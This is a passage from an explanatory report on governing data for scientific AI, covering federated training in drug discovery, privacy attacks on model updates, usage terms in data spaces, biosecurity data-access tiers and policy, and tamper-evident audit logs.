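Manufacturers must design connected products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can access the data easily and, where feasible, directly. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed an additional ground for refusing access, a high risk that a trade secret would reach companies in countries with weaker legal protection.

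The Data Act does little for drug discovery, because a company's test results are not data from a product it has sold to someone else. Drug companies that want to learn from each other's data have to make their own arrangements.

### Federated training

In federated training, the model travels to the data. Several firms train one model together, and each keeps its records on its own computers:

1. A coordinator sends every firm the same copy of the model.
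2. Each firm trains its copy for a short time on its own records, which changes the model's weights.
3. Each firm sends back its new weights, or just the changes. This is its update.
4. The coordinator averages the updates to get a new shared model.
5. The coordinator sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

A single weight in a model shared by three firms might start at 0.50. After local training, it is 0.56 at the first firm, 0.48 at the second and 0.61 at the third. All three start the next round from the average, 0.55. Real models have millions of weights, and coordinators often give firms with more data more influence on the average.

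Rittig (2025), in *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes*, tested federated learning on two problems from the chemical industry: predicting how liquids behave when mixed, and modelling a distillation column. In both, models trained jointly by simulated companies were significantly more accurate than models each company trained alone, and could come close to a model trained on all the data in one place. Real companies, however, label and measure things differently. Federated training does not remove those differences, and it makes them harder to spot because nobody can look at all the data together.

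Keeping a record on site does not settle who has rights in it. If a biotech partner's contract limits the use of data on compound 4471 to a joint project, training a shared model on that data would probably breach the contract, even if the data stayed on site.

### MELLODDY

The first large test in the drug industry was MELLODDY, an EU-backed project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a model on more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements of over 21 million compounds to predict how molecules act in the body. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* calls the project's platform the first of its kind at industrial scale.

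Even preparing a fair test was difficult, because similar compounds should all go into either the training set or the test set. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* points out that the firms could not compare their collections to find similar compounds, since any similarity would show one firm that another was working on the same chemistry. Instead, each firm can apply the same rule to its own compounds, so that related molecules are put in the same group whichever firm holds them.

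All ten companies gained, but not by much. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports improvements of 4 and 2 per cent on the project's two kinds of prediction. These figures measure how much of the gap to a perfect score the shared model closed. If a company's own model scored 0.70 out of 1, closing 4 per cent of the remaining 0.30 would raise it to 0.712. A measure of how many compounds the models could make confident predictions about rose by a median of 12 per cent. That may have been more useful, since chemists mostly want predictions for molecules unlike those they have already made.

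### Protein models trained on private structures

A more recent project, the first by the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, produced much larger gains. The network is a group of nine drug companies organised by Apheris, a Berlin software firm. The project improved a co-folding model, which predicts the three-dimensional shape that a protein and another molecule form when they bind. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so a good prediction saves laboratory work.

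Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* notes that the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, has more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug. Five network members (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) had 20,167 private structures between them, which roughly tripled the supply.

The five firms started from OpenFold3, an open model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the work. The firms first agreed on a common file format, quality thresholds and a way of splitting the data, and each then checked its own files, since no one else could. Each firm used 16 graphics processors and sent the coordinator an update of roughly 2 gigabytes after every ten training steps. The coordinator had to wait for all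 five updates, so a firm that took 24 seconds longer per round than the rest would add more than three hours over 500 rounds. The effort took less than ten weeks.

The firms held back 1,056 private structures for testing, from projects unlikely to appear in the other firms' training data. Apheris' *alphafold is running out of data* gives the main results. *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), gives the results for Boltz-2, the best public model in the comparison.

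| Model | Contact area predicted well | Drug molecule placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3, before the extra training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Federated model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

"Correctly" means within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre). AlphaFold3 places more than 75 per cent of molecules that accurately on a popular public benchmark. The much lower scores here suggest that such benchmarks overstate the models' accuracy, because public data barely cover many of the proteins that drug companies study.

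The team trained a second model on the public archive up to November 2025 without any private data. It did clearly worse than the federated model, so newer public structures alone do not explain the federated model's improvement. The federated model also beat every model that a single firm had trained on its own structures, and it improved at predicting how proteins bind to each other, although nobody had trained it to do that. 网易 points out that the team did not test it on public benchmarks or against the newest models, so it is unclear how it compares with current systems. Gabriele Corso, who heads the company behind Boltz, has also seen a clear improvement after training on drug companies' private data.

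The companies that took part own the weights, and academic researchers will not get the model. The main alternative is to produce new public data. OpenBind, a British-led project that began in 2025, aims to publish more than 500,000 structures within five years and released its first dataset and model in August 2026. Anyone can use public structures, including the firms that kept theirs private, but producing them takes time and public money.

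*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, through which Eli Lilly lets other firms use some of its models if they allow Lilly to train on their data. Five companies are also piloting federated training for antibodies and other biological drugs. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have begun AISB Bind, which will train a model to predict how strongly a molecule binds to its target.

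### What an update can still reveal

Updates are calculated from the data, and sometimes an attacker can reverse the calculation. Suppose a model's first layer takes a chemical fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that marks which fragments a compound contains. If a firm trains on a single compound, the change for each weight in that layer is an error signal, *e*, multiplied by the matching input, *x*. The change for the bias, a constant that the layer adds, is *e* alone. Anyone who sees both can divide:

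```
change for weight i = e × x_i
change for the bias = e
x_i = change for weight i ÷ change for the bias
```

If an update changes four weights by 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.4 and the bias by 0.4, dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives the compound's fingerprint, 1, 0, 1, 1. When thousands of compounds contribute to one update, the same division gives only a blend of their fingerprints, which is much harder to separate. In the AISB run, each update covered ten steps of eight batches each.

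A method called secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the coordinator. The three firms in the earlier example changed their weight by +0.06, −0.02 and +0.11. Before sending these changes, they add secret numbers that they have chosen to sum to zero, say 3.20, −1.15 and −2.05. The coordinator receives 3.26, −1.17 and −1.94, which mean nothing separately but add up to the correct total of 0.15.

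The protection is weaker in a small group. A firm can subtract its own update from the total, and if there are only two firms, the result is the other's update. The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* also describes attacks on the finished model, which every participant receives. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from the total or the model.

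Apheris tested the AISB model with attacks that tried to reconstruct training data or determine whether a given structure was in the training set, and found no usable leak. To confirm that a compound was in the set, an attacker would need its complete experimental structure, so the attack would reveal little. But a rival member who had made the same compound would have that structure, and might learn that another member was working on it. This is probably rare, but members have access to the model and a commercial reason to try the attack.

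### Machine-readable terms in industrial data spaces

Companies that share data can attach terms that software can read. A data space is a network whose members exchange data directly under common rules. In Catena-X, a data space for the car industry, each member runs a program called a connector. The supplier's connector lists the available data and its terms, and the transfer starts only after the customer's connector accepts those terms. Many data spaces write their terms in ODRL, a W3C language whose main kinds of rule are permissions, prohibitions and duties.

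Suppose a battery maker offers a carmaker the test results of 2,000 cells:

```
permission:  use
  purpose:   train a battery-ageing model
  until:     31 December 2027
prohibition: pass on to others
duty:        delete within 30 days of expiry
```

| Term | What software can enforce | What remains a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Members only | Refusing a connector without a valid certificate | That the person using it is authorised |
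| Purpose | Refusing a request that states another purpose | That the stated purpose is the real one |
| End date | Refusing transfers after that date | That the carmaker stops using the files it has |
| No passing on | Nothing, once the carmaker has the files | All of it |
| Deletion | Asking for a confirmation and logging it | That every copy is gone |

The software enforces terms much better before the transfer than after it. To enforce the last three terms, the battery maker would have to keep the files and let the carmaker run its code where they are stored, as in federated training or a trusted research environment. Some usage-control systems instead make the recipient open the data in approved software that enforces the terms, but then the supplier has to trust a computer that the recipient controls.

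Machine-readable terms are still worth having. Both connectors log the agreement, so neither side can later dispute what the terms were or when they accepted them. Such a log would also help the battery maker show a court that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. However, the example has no term covering the trained model, and the battery maker should add one.

### Records from regulated industry

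Companies that make medicines already know how to keep records that outsiders can check. Inspectors of factories, safety studies and clinical trials expect data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). Attributable means that a record shows who made it, contemporaneous means that the person made it at the time of the work and not later from memory, and original means that the company keeps the first recording or a verified copy.

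The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required audit trails for electronic records since 1997, under a rule known as Part 11. If a technician weighs 10.02 grams of an ingredient, types 10.20 and corrects the entry an hour later, the system must keep both values, with the time of each and the name of the person who entered it. The technician must not be able to switch the trail off.

Applying the same practice to training data would fill several gaps that reviewers have found in public datasets. If the hospital fellow who removed 2,600 CT scans had worked in such a system, each removal and each changed label would have left an entry. Annex 22, a 2025 EU draft on AI in medicine manufacturing, moves partway toward this by asking companies to document how they selected test data and kept them separate from the training data.

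The rules do not prevent deliberate deception. The generic drug maker Ranbaxy was subject to them, yet in 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling substandard medicines and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. But inspectors could compare the company's statements with its records, which someone reusing a table from Kaggle cannot do.

A larger limitation for AI is that most of these rules apply only after a company has chosen a promising compound. They largely exclude early discovery work, which supplies most of the data for models like MELLODDY's. Full regulatory record-keeping at that stage would be slow and expensive, and few chemists would welcome it. A lighter version would keep the original instrument file, the name and date, the history of changes, and the project code that leads to the contract. Electronic laboratory notebooks can already capture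 the first three, but companies usually have to add the project code themselves. For older records, the people who knew which contract applied may have left.

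## Dual-use review of scientific data

Dual-use review examines whether data could help someone cause serious harm. That risk can remain even when a company knows who made every record in its database and which contract covers it.

The other three checks protect people who can give or refuse permission, such as a dataset's owner or the patients it describes. Dual-use review protects people whom a misused dataset might harm, and since nobody can ask them for permission, someone has to judge the risk on the public's behalf. That judgement can go out of date even if the data stay the same. A table of measurements that only a few virologists could use in 2015 may be far more useful now to someone who can train a model on it. Mistakes are also hard to correct, since nobody can recall high-risk biological data once they are on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out.

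Most rules on sharing scientific data pay little attention to misuse. According to the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the NIH's policies on genetic data mainly protect the privacy of the people who supplied the data and do not address how viral or bacterial data could be misused. The NIH's 2003 data-sharing policy allowed exemptions on biosafety or national security grounds, but researchers had to request them.

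### Reviewing experiments before they start

Governments have overseen risky biology for decades, but they have mostly reviewed experiments rather than data. In 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms, and the NIH turned them into guidelines for laboratories. In 2004 the US National Research Council recommended extra review for "experiments of concern". US government policies from 2012 and 2014 required such review for certain federally funded work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Guidance from 2017 covered research that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and a 2024 policy combined it with the 2012 and 2014 policies.

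Reviewing an experiment in advance makes sense if the main danger is a laboratory accident or a pathogen with new abilities. It works less well when the danger comes from training AI on the results. Reviewers usually can't foresee what a developer might do with the results ten years later, and a developer who downloads them handles no pathogen, so there is no experiment to review.

In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, and directed the White House science office to replace the 2024 policy. The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that there was no practical reason for the delay.

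The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously damage society. Projects that might cross that line can receive federal funding only after a new independent body has reviewed them and confirmed that they don't. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a project falls into either group, and the institution must certify the statement. The review body should normally answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false statement.

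Agencies are still putting the policy into practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, keeps the projects NIH had already flagged on hold until the review body exists and NIH has issued its own guidance. The body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows until mid-January 2027. By early December, NIH appears not to have issued a notice lifting the pause.

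Opinions differ on whether the new policy is clearer than the old ones. ASPR (2026), the US health department's preparedness office, presents it as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. But *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. Their worry seems justified, because the policy drops the fixed list of agents and researchers now have to decide whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood".

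The policy barely covers the computational reuse of data. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. It applies once someone proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory. Its definition of serious damage includes an "information hazard", and a project's safety plan can limit what the team shares, so reviewers can ask about the data that a new experiment will produce. But a developer who trains a model on existing results needs no review under the policy. The White House has promised only that a group of agencies will monitor developments that combine biology and AI. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from August, would extend the agency's laboratory safety rules to all biohazards, but it too is about how people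 handle organisms.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

The most developed proposal for reviewing the data themselves is the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), which grade data by what an AI model could learn from them. Nearly all biological data would fall into the lowest level and stay unrestricted. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, makes the case for the levels, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls in more detail.

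| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below | Open | Monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Traits that matter for pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Also hardware keys and hidden markers that identify a leaked copy |
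| BDL-3 | Traits that make viruses dangerous to people | Approval of the use | Also work inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural forms | Screening in advance | As BDL-3, with stricter identity checks |

The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so a BDL-3 dataset need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

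Some of these steps already exist for data about people. The NIH's All of Us programme, which collects Americans' health records and genomes, approves users instead of reviewing every project, much as BDL-2 would. According to the National Academies, a user's institution signs an agreement, and the user takes courses, passes an exam and publishes a short description of each study. Researchers can train models on the programme's platform but can't export them. Bloomfield and colleagues want the same restriction on the weights of models trained on the most hazardous pathogen data. They would also extend the output check for private records to cover dangerous biological content.

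Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that other safeguards are less mature. A hidden marker may not survive editing of the data. Software needs a record of normal behaviour before it can recognise unusual behaviour, and false alarms would interfere with legitimate work. Hiding the raw data even from the people analysing them "may be very difficult or impossible". In practice, the top two levels would depend mainly on the trusted research environment and the people who approve access to it.

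The proposal pays as much attention to who decides as to the technology. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They don't want the NIH in charge, because it funds much of the research that it would have to police. A new dataset would go through up to four steps:

1. Before collecting any data, the lead researcher assigns a level, ideally with a simple tool that the Board provides.
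2. An institutional or regional committee checks the level within a guaranteed time.
3. For a small group of more worrying experiments, the Board does the review itself.
4. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to an independent body.

The guaranteed time and the appeal are meant to address complaints about the NIH's data access committees, which can take months to decide, give reasons that scientists find obscure, and offer little or no way to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues do not suggest a number of days, and too long a deadline would allow the same delays.

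The rules would cover only newly created data but, unlike the July policy, would bind everyone, including companies that take no federal money. If Congress is slow to act, the NIH could begin by writing the rules into its grants, although that would leave out the private sector. Congress would also have to fund a shared platform with enough computing power to train AI models, because small laboratories could not build their own.

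The proposal has less formal backing than Axios suggested when it wrote that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. They had endorsed an appeal, issued after a conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, to keep AI from being used for harm such as bioweapons development. The appeal called for controls on access to data, but a smaller group developed the five levels later. Only four of the *Science* paper's twelve authors had joined the appeal.

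### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The case for controlling data rests on the claim that a model's training data determine what it can do. Two developers effectively tested this claim when they left out viral data as a precaution. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, removed viral proteins from its training data, and the model then did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world, removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

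Someone can partly undo the exclusion of data by later training the model on it, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues also want to control access to the data.

These results are good evidence that viral data matter, but they support some levels better than others. Both developers removed whole classes of data, most of which would be in BDL-1, the level with the lightest restrictions. The strict controls at BDL-3 and BDL-4 depend on the further claim that the more dangerous abilities come from functional data, which measure what a virus does rather than record its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues call this an assumption. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models, but the two groups overlap, so this is not independent support. Comparing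 models trained with and without particular kinds of data would give better evidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask for such studies.

Excluding data also has a drawback, because a model that performs poorly on human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines. Each developer currently has to weigh this tradeoff alone. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some make their best guess.

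### Hard-to-define risks and public data

The National Academies doubt that anyone can pick out the risky data in advance. Developers can't easily tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. They therefore can't remove just the records that would help a model predict whether a virus is becoming more virulent and keep those that would help it confirm that a vaccine is harmless. The main option is to exclude large amounts of data, and the National Academies expect that to hinder research more than it helps security.

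Bloomfield and colleagues can answer part of this. Their levels restrict who may use the data, but approved researchers could still train on all of it inside a secure platform. Researchers would face delays and paperwork but would not lose the data. Risk would still be hard to define, because somebody has to decide where BDL-2 ends and BDL-3 begins. They reply that the present levels are hypotheses, which the Board would test and revise regularly.

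A related objection is that models may be able to learn dangerous abilities from genetic sequences alone. Several models already predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus multiplies, without any functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework would need revision if large numbers of sequences proved sufficient. The obvious revision would be to move sequences to a higher level, but this would affect many more people, because laboratories and health agencies share viral sequences every day. The World Health Organization (WHO) considers this sharing crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking drug resistance, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*. The same article cites experts who question whether excluding data would limit AI much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

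Much of the relevant data is also public already. Bloomfield and colleagues aim to stop the public stock from growing, not to withdraw existing data, so the effect would build up slowly. If 100,000 measurements of some sensitive kind are public today and laboratories add 50,000 a year, controls on new data would protect a third of all the measurements after one year and two thirds after four. The controls would achieve little if the old data were already enough to train a dangerous model, but they would protect more than these figures suggest if newer experiments are larger and more precise, as they usually are in biology.

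For models trained on public data, any control has to apply to the model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, discusses the data levels alongside a framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, that sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk and asks for more checks on users as the risk rises. A developer can offer a risky tool through an online service, keep the weights private and watch for misuse. The post, by an academic who sits on promotion committees, warns that universities reward researchers for publishing their code and weights openly, and that most committees would not count a controlled release as an achievement. Committees would probably treat the controlled release of a dataset the same way.

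### The outbreak objection

In an epidemic, researchers need each other's data within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a later post from the same university, applies the levels to the events of 2020. Scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus infected human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. The post estimates that much of this laboratory work would have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

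The genome would probably have been in BDL-1, which has logging and download limits but doesn't require approval for each project. Most of the delay would have affected the laboratory studies.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem. They want governments to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, and in the *Science* paper they suggest that expert panels could make such exceptions. But according to the post, a panel would have had to decide in January 2020, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread and perhaps before the panel had even met.

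The WHO declared an international health emergency on 30 January, 20 days after the SARS-CoV-2 genome appeared, and a pandemic on 11 March, 61 days after the genome. A panel that waited for either announcement would have held back data while companies were choosing their vaccine designs. A 30-day review, the limit the July policy sets for urgent decisions about experiments, would have ended on 9 February if it had begun when the genome appeared.

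A better arrangement would lift restrictions automatically once a health authority confirms that a new virus is spreading between people, and let the panel restore them for particular data. Anything released in the first weeks would stay public after the outbreak ends, but getting a vaccine weeks earlier is probably worth that when a virus is already spreading. An automatic trigger would not cover the years before an outbreak. Vaccine designers in 2020 also drew on earlier research into related coronaviruses, and the proposal would have limited some of that research to approved researchers. How quickly new teams could get approval would therefore matter as much as the exception for outbreaks.

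### Expertise and borders

Bloomfield and colleagues agree with critics that reviewers have often lacked the knowledge they needed. Earlier dual-use policies asked scientists whether someone could have "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would produce a more infectious pathogen, and university ethics committees regularly judge studies far outside their members' fields. They propose leaving local reviewers less to judge. The Board would write rules that name the family of viruses, the property under study and the quantity of data, so that two committees reviewing the same dataset would reach the same answer.

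The Board would still have to predict what future models could do with each kind of data. Pannu told Axios that "we don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends", and considers this a reason to take precautions early. It is also a reason to expect errors in the first version of the rules. Even so, the Board would be better equipped than the reviewers under the July policy, which requires institutional committees to have at least five members with life science expertise. The fields the policy lists for the national review body include cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement but not AI, although the body may add others.

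No national rule can stop a laboratory abroad from publishing the same kind of data. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, discuss the importance of American leadership, given that US laboratories generate most of the data that would fall into the high levels. If so, US rules would cover most of this data at first, but their coverage would shrink as laboratories elsewhere catch up, or if companies moved their work to avoid the rules.

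Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if all countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules. They think agreement is possible, citing the Human Genome Project as a precedent. But that project involved publishing data, whereas this system would require countries to withhold some. Countries that send virus samples to foreign laboratories might object to needing approval to see the results, which is one reason to expect slow negotiations.

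### Recommendations and bills in Washington

Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) address biological data as part of a larger biosecurity plan in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report that Harvard's Belfer Center published in August. They recommend a dedicated federal office to oversee biological data, wider use of access controls based on how sensitive a dataset is, and a requirement that AI developers disclose more about the biological data they train on. The disclosure requirement would reach further than the data levels because it would also apply to models trained on old public data. The federal office differs from the independent board that Bloomfield and colleagues want. It might be quicker to set up but easier for an administration to influence.

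Congress has not passed a law of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, no federal legislation gives any agency broad authority to regulate AI in the biological sciences. The bills that deal with data mainly aim to make more of it usable:

- The Web of Biological Data Act would have the Department of Energy build a central resource that combines biological datasets for researchers. A bipartisan group introduced it on 11 June 2026, according to NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), a press release from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, lists no action since then.
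- The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would tell the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards for biological data used in AI, and would make some federally funded projects meet them, according to NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026).
- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, applies at a later stage. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that it would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they request.

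Unlike data controls, screening DNA orders can catch a dangerous order regardless of the model or dataset used. But the screening software must recognise the sequence as dangerous, which is harder for a new design than for a known pathogen. Using both measures would work better than using either alone.

A central data resource would also be a natural place to apply access levels, since its managers would already be sorting and describing the data. If they added the levels only after releasing the data, the levels would not restrict copies people had already downloaded.

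### Chemical and materials data

Chemistry and materials science seem to have no equivalent of the Biosecurity Data Levels. The July policy covers only the life sciences and leaves existing US export controls in force. These controls restrict exports of listed goods and of the unpublished technical information needed to make them, such as how to process certain alloys for missiles. A company may need a government licence to pool such data with a foreign partner to train a model, or to show them to a foreign employee in the United States.

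Export controls depend on who receives the information, but published information usually falls outside the rules for commercial goods, as does most university research that scientists intend to publish. A materials scientist can therefore often post a dataset for anyone to download, even though a company would need a licence to send similar unpublished data to one foreign customer. Nuclear weapon design is an exception, because US law treats information about it as secret from the moment anyone creates it.

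The Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare certain chemicals and accept inspections of the plants that handle them. It sets no rules for datasets or for models trained on them.

The lack of outside review before companies pool data is most serious for toxicity data, which drug companies already share with each other, as in eTRANSAFE. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model built to avoid toxic molecules could be made to propose them instead. Anyone who wanted to use such a molecule would still have to make it, and controls on chemicals apply at that point.

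For now, that review falls to the data steward. Before pooling chemical or materials data, a steward can ask a specialist whether export rules cover any of the records and how a participant could use the finished model to cause harm. The steward should also keep the specialist's written answer with the dataset, because the next person to reuse the data will have the same questions and may know much less about the chemistry.

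## How an auditor can check a dataset's record

A dataset's record may include a consent form, a licence, a specialist's written answer about misuse or a statement that someone has deleted a file. These help the next user only if that person has some reason to believe them. In an audit, someone other than the party responsible checks whether people followed stated rules. An audit needs a claim, evidence for it, a test that could show it to be false, and a tester who does not answer to the person making the claim.

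Suppose a hospital states that it left 41 patients out of a dataset because they had opted out of research. A records officer from another hospital can test this statement by searching the dataset for the study numbers on the hospital's list of those patients. If the hospital has destroyed the list, its statement may still be true, but nobody can test it. Most confirmations of deletion have the same weakness, because the only evidence is the confirmation itself.

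### One decision, written down

The hospital in the earlier provenance example released 12,250 CT scans, 9,400 of its own and 2,850 from a public collection. Suppose a university asks to use them to train a model that finds lung nodules, small growths that are sometimes cancer. The hospital agrees on 2 November 2026 and records its reasons. All the details are invented.

| Condition | Claim | Evidence attached | Signed by | Expires |
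|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Every scan comes from the hospital's scanners or from version 2.1.0 of the public collection | Provenance file, checksums, exclusion rules, a column with each scan's source | Data engineer | When any file changes |
| Usage rights | The collection's CC BY licence permits training, and no supplier has rights in the hospital's scans | Licence text saved on the day of download; contract with the scanner's maker | Hospital lawyer | 31 October 2028, when the contract ends |
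| Consent | The ethics board waived consent for research on lung disease, and staff left out 41 patients who had opted out | Waiver letter and its number; consent codes; study numbers of the 41 | Chair of the ethics board | 30 June 2027 |
| Risk of misuse | The reviewer found no way in which the scans could help someone cause serious harm | The questions asked and the written reasons | Reviewer from another hospital | 2 November 2027, or when the planned use changes |

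All four conditions have to hold at once, so the whole approval lapses on 30 June 2027. The record should state what happens to the model on that date, for instance that the university may keep it but may not train a new one.

An auditor can check each row without relying on the hospital. Recalculating the checksums shows whether the university has the files that the hospital approved. The auditor can compare the saved licence with the text on the collection's own site, and ask the ethics board whether the waiver number is genuine and what the waiver covers. Codes from the Data Use Ontology would let software confirm that lung nodules fall within "lung disease", but a person would still have to check that the codes match the waiver.

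Three of the four people who signed may work for the hospital, so their signatures do not make the record independent. Each signature makes one named person answerable for one claim, so the auditor knows whom to ask about it.

### A log that shows tampering

The auditor also needs to know that nobody rewrote the record after a complaint. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry's code is a checksum of the entry and the previous entry's code, so changing one entry changes its code and every code after it.

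Real systems use SHA-256 or a similar method, but a toy rule shows the principle with small numbers:

```
new code = remainder when (31 × previous code + entry) is divided by 997
```

The hospital logs how many scans it had after each step, starting from a code of 0. Later, someone changes a count from 9,400 to 9,900 to make it look as if the research fellow excluded fewer scans.

| Step | Entry | Original code | Code after the change |
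|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification | 12,000 | 36 | 36 |
| Filtering | 9,400, changed to 9,900 | 546 | 49 |
| Merging | 12,250 | 263 | 808 |

Anyone who wrote down the code 263 when the hospital made the last entry can see that the log has changed. But if the hospital has the only copy, it can recalculate every code and present 808 as the original. The hospital therefore has to send the latest code to someone outside, such as the ethics board or a journal, each time it adds an entry.

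The toy rule is also easy to cheat, since changing 9,400 to 10,397 still gives the code 546. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 code.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a chain of this kind for AI training. The auditor recalculates a code for the list of training documents, replays the chain, checks that its first and last codes match the starting and finished models, and looks for contradictions among the logged results. These checks show that the ledger is intact, but not that the developer did the calculations correctly.

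The same limit applies to the hospital's log. If someone enters an invented waiver number on the first day, the chain will preserve it unchanged. Several authors who used the Kaggle stroke table named a source that cannot have been right, and a hash chain would not have prevented that. The chain does fix the order of events, and an outside copy of each code also shows that the entry existed by a certain date. Part of the Foresight dispute was about whether a GP advisory group had ever discussed the model, which a log with dated entries could have settled quickly.

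### Signed statements and Merkle trees

A digital signature ties an entry to whoever made it. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer approved exactly this text. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, combine signatures with a shared log in a standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical rules for the internet. The design is aimed at software suppliers but works for statements about any product, so a data steward could use it too.

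The hospital's lawyer would sign the claim about licences and send it to a log run by someone else. The log's operator checks that the claim meets the log's entry rules, adds it and returns a signed receipt. An auditor can verify the receipt years later without contacting the operator. The hospital can encrypt the claim because the operator does not need to read it.

Such a log may hold millions of statements, and replaying the whole chain to check one of them would be slow, so the operator can use a Merkle tree instead. With eight statements, the operator calculates a code for each, combines the codes in pairs to get four, combines those to get two, and combines the two into a single top code. To prove that statement 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the code for statement 4, the combined code for statements 1 and 2, and the combined code for 5 to 8. The auditor uses these and statement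 3 to recalculate the top code. This proof takes three codes, and a proof for a log of a million statements takes only 20.

The log's operator could also cheat by showing the hospital one version of the log and the auditor another, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. People can detect it by comparing the top codes they have received. Website certificates already rely on logs of this type. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone with a signed timestamp can demand proof that the log contains the entry, and failure to supply that proof is evidence of a fault.

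Birkholz and colleagues state that transparency makes dishonest signers accountable but does not prevent dishonesty. They also warn that a signature may still verify after the signed information has become unreliable. If the ethics board withdraws its waiver, the hospital should add a signed statement of the withdrawal and leave the old statement in place.

### Automated checks

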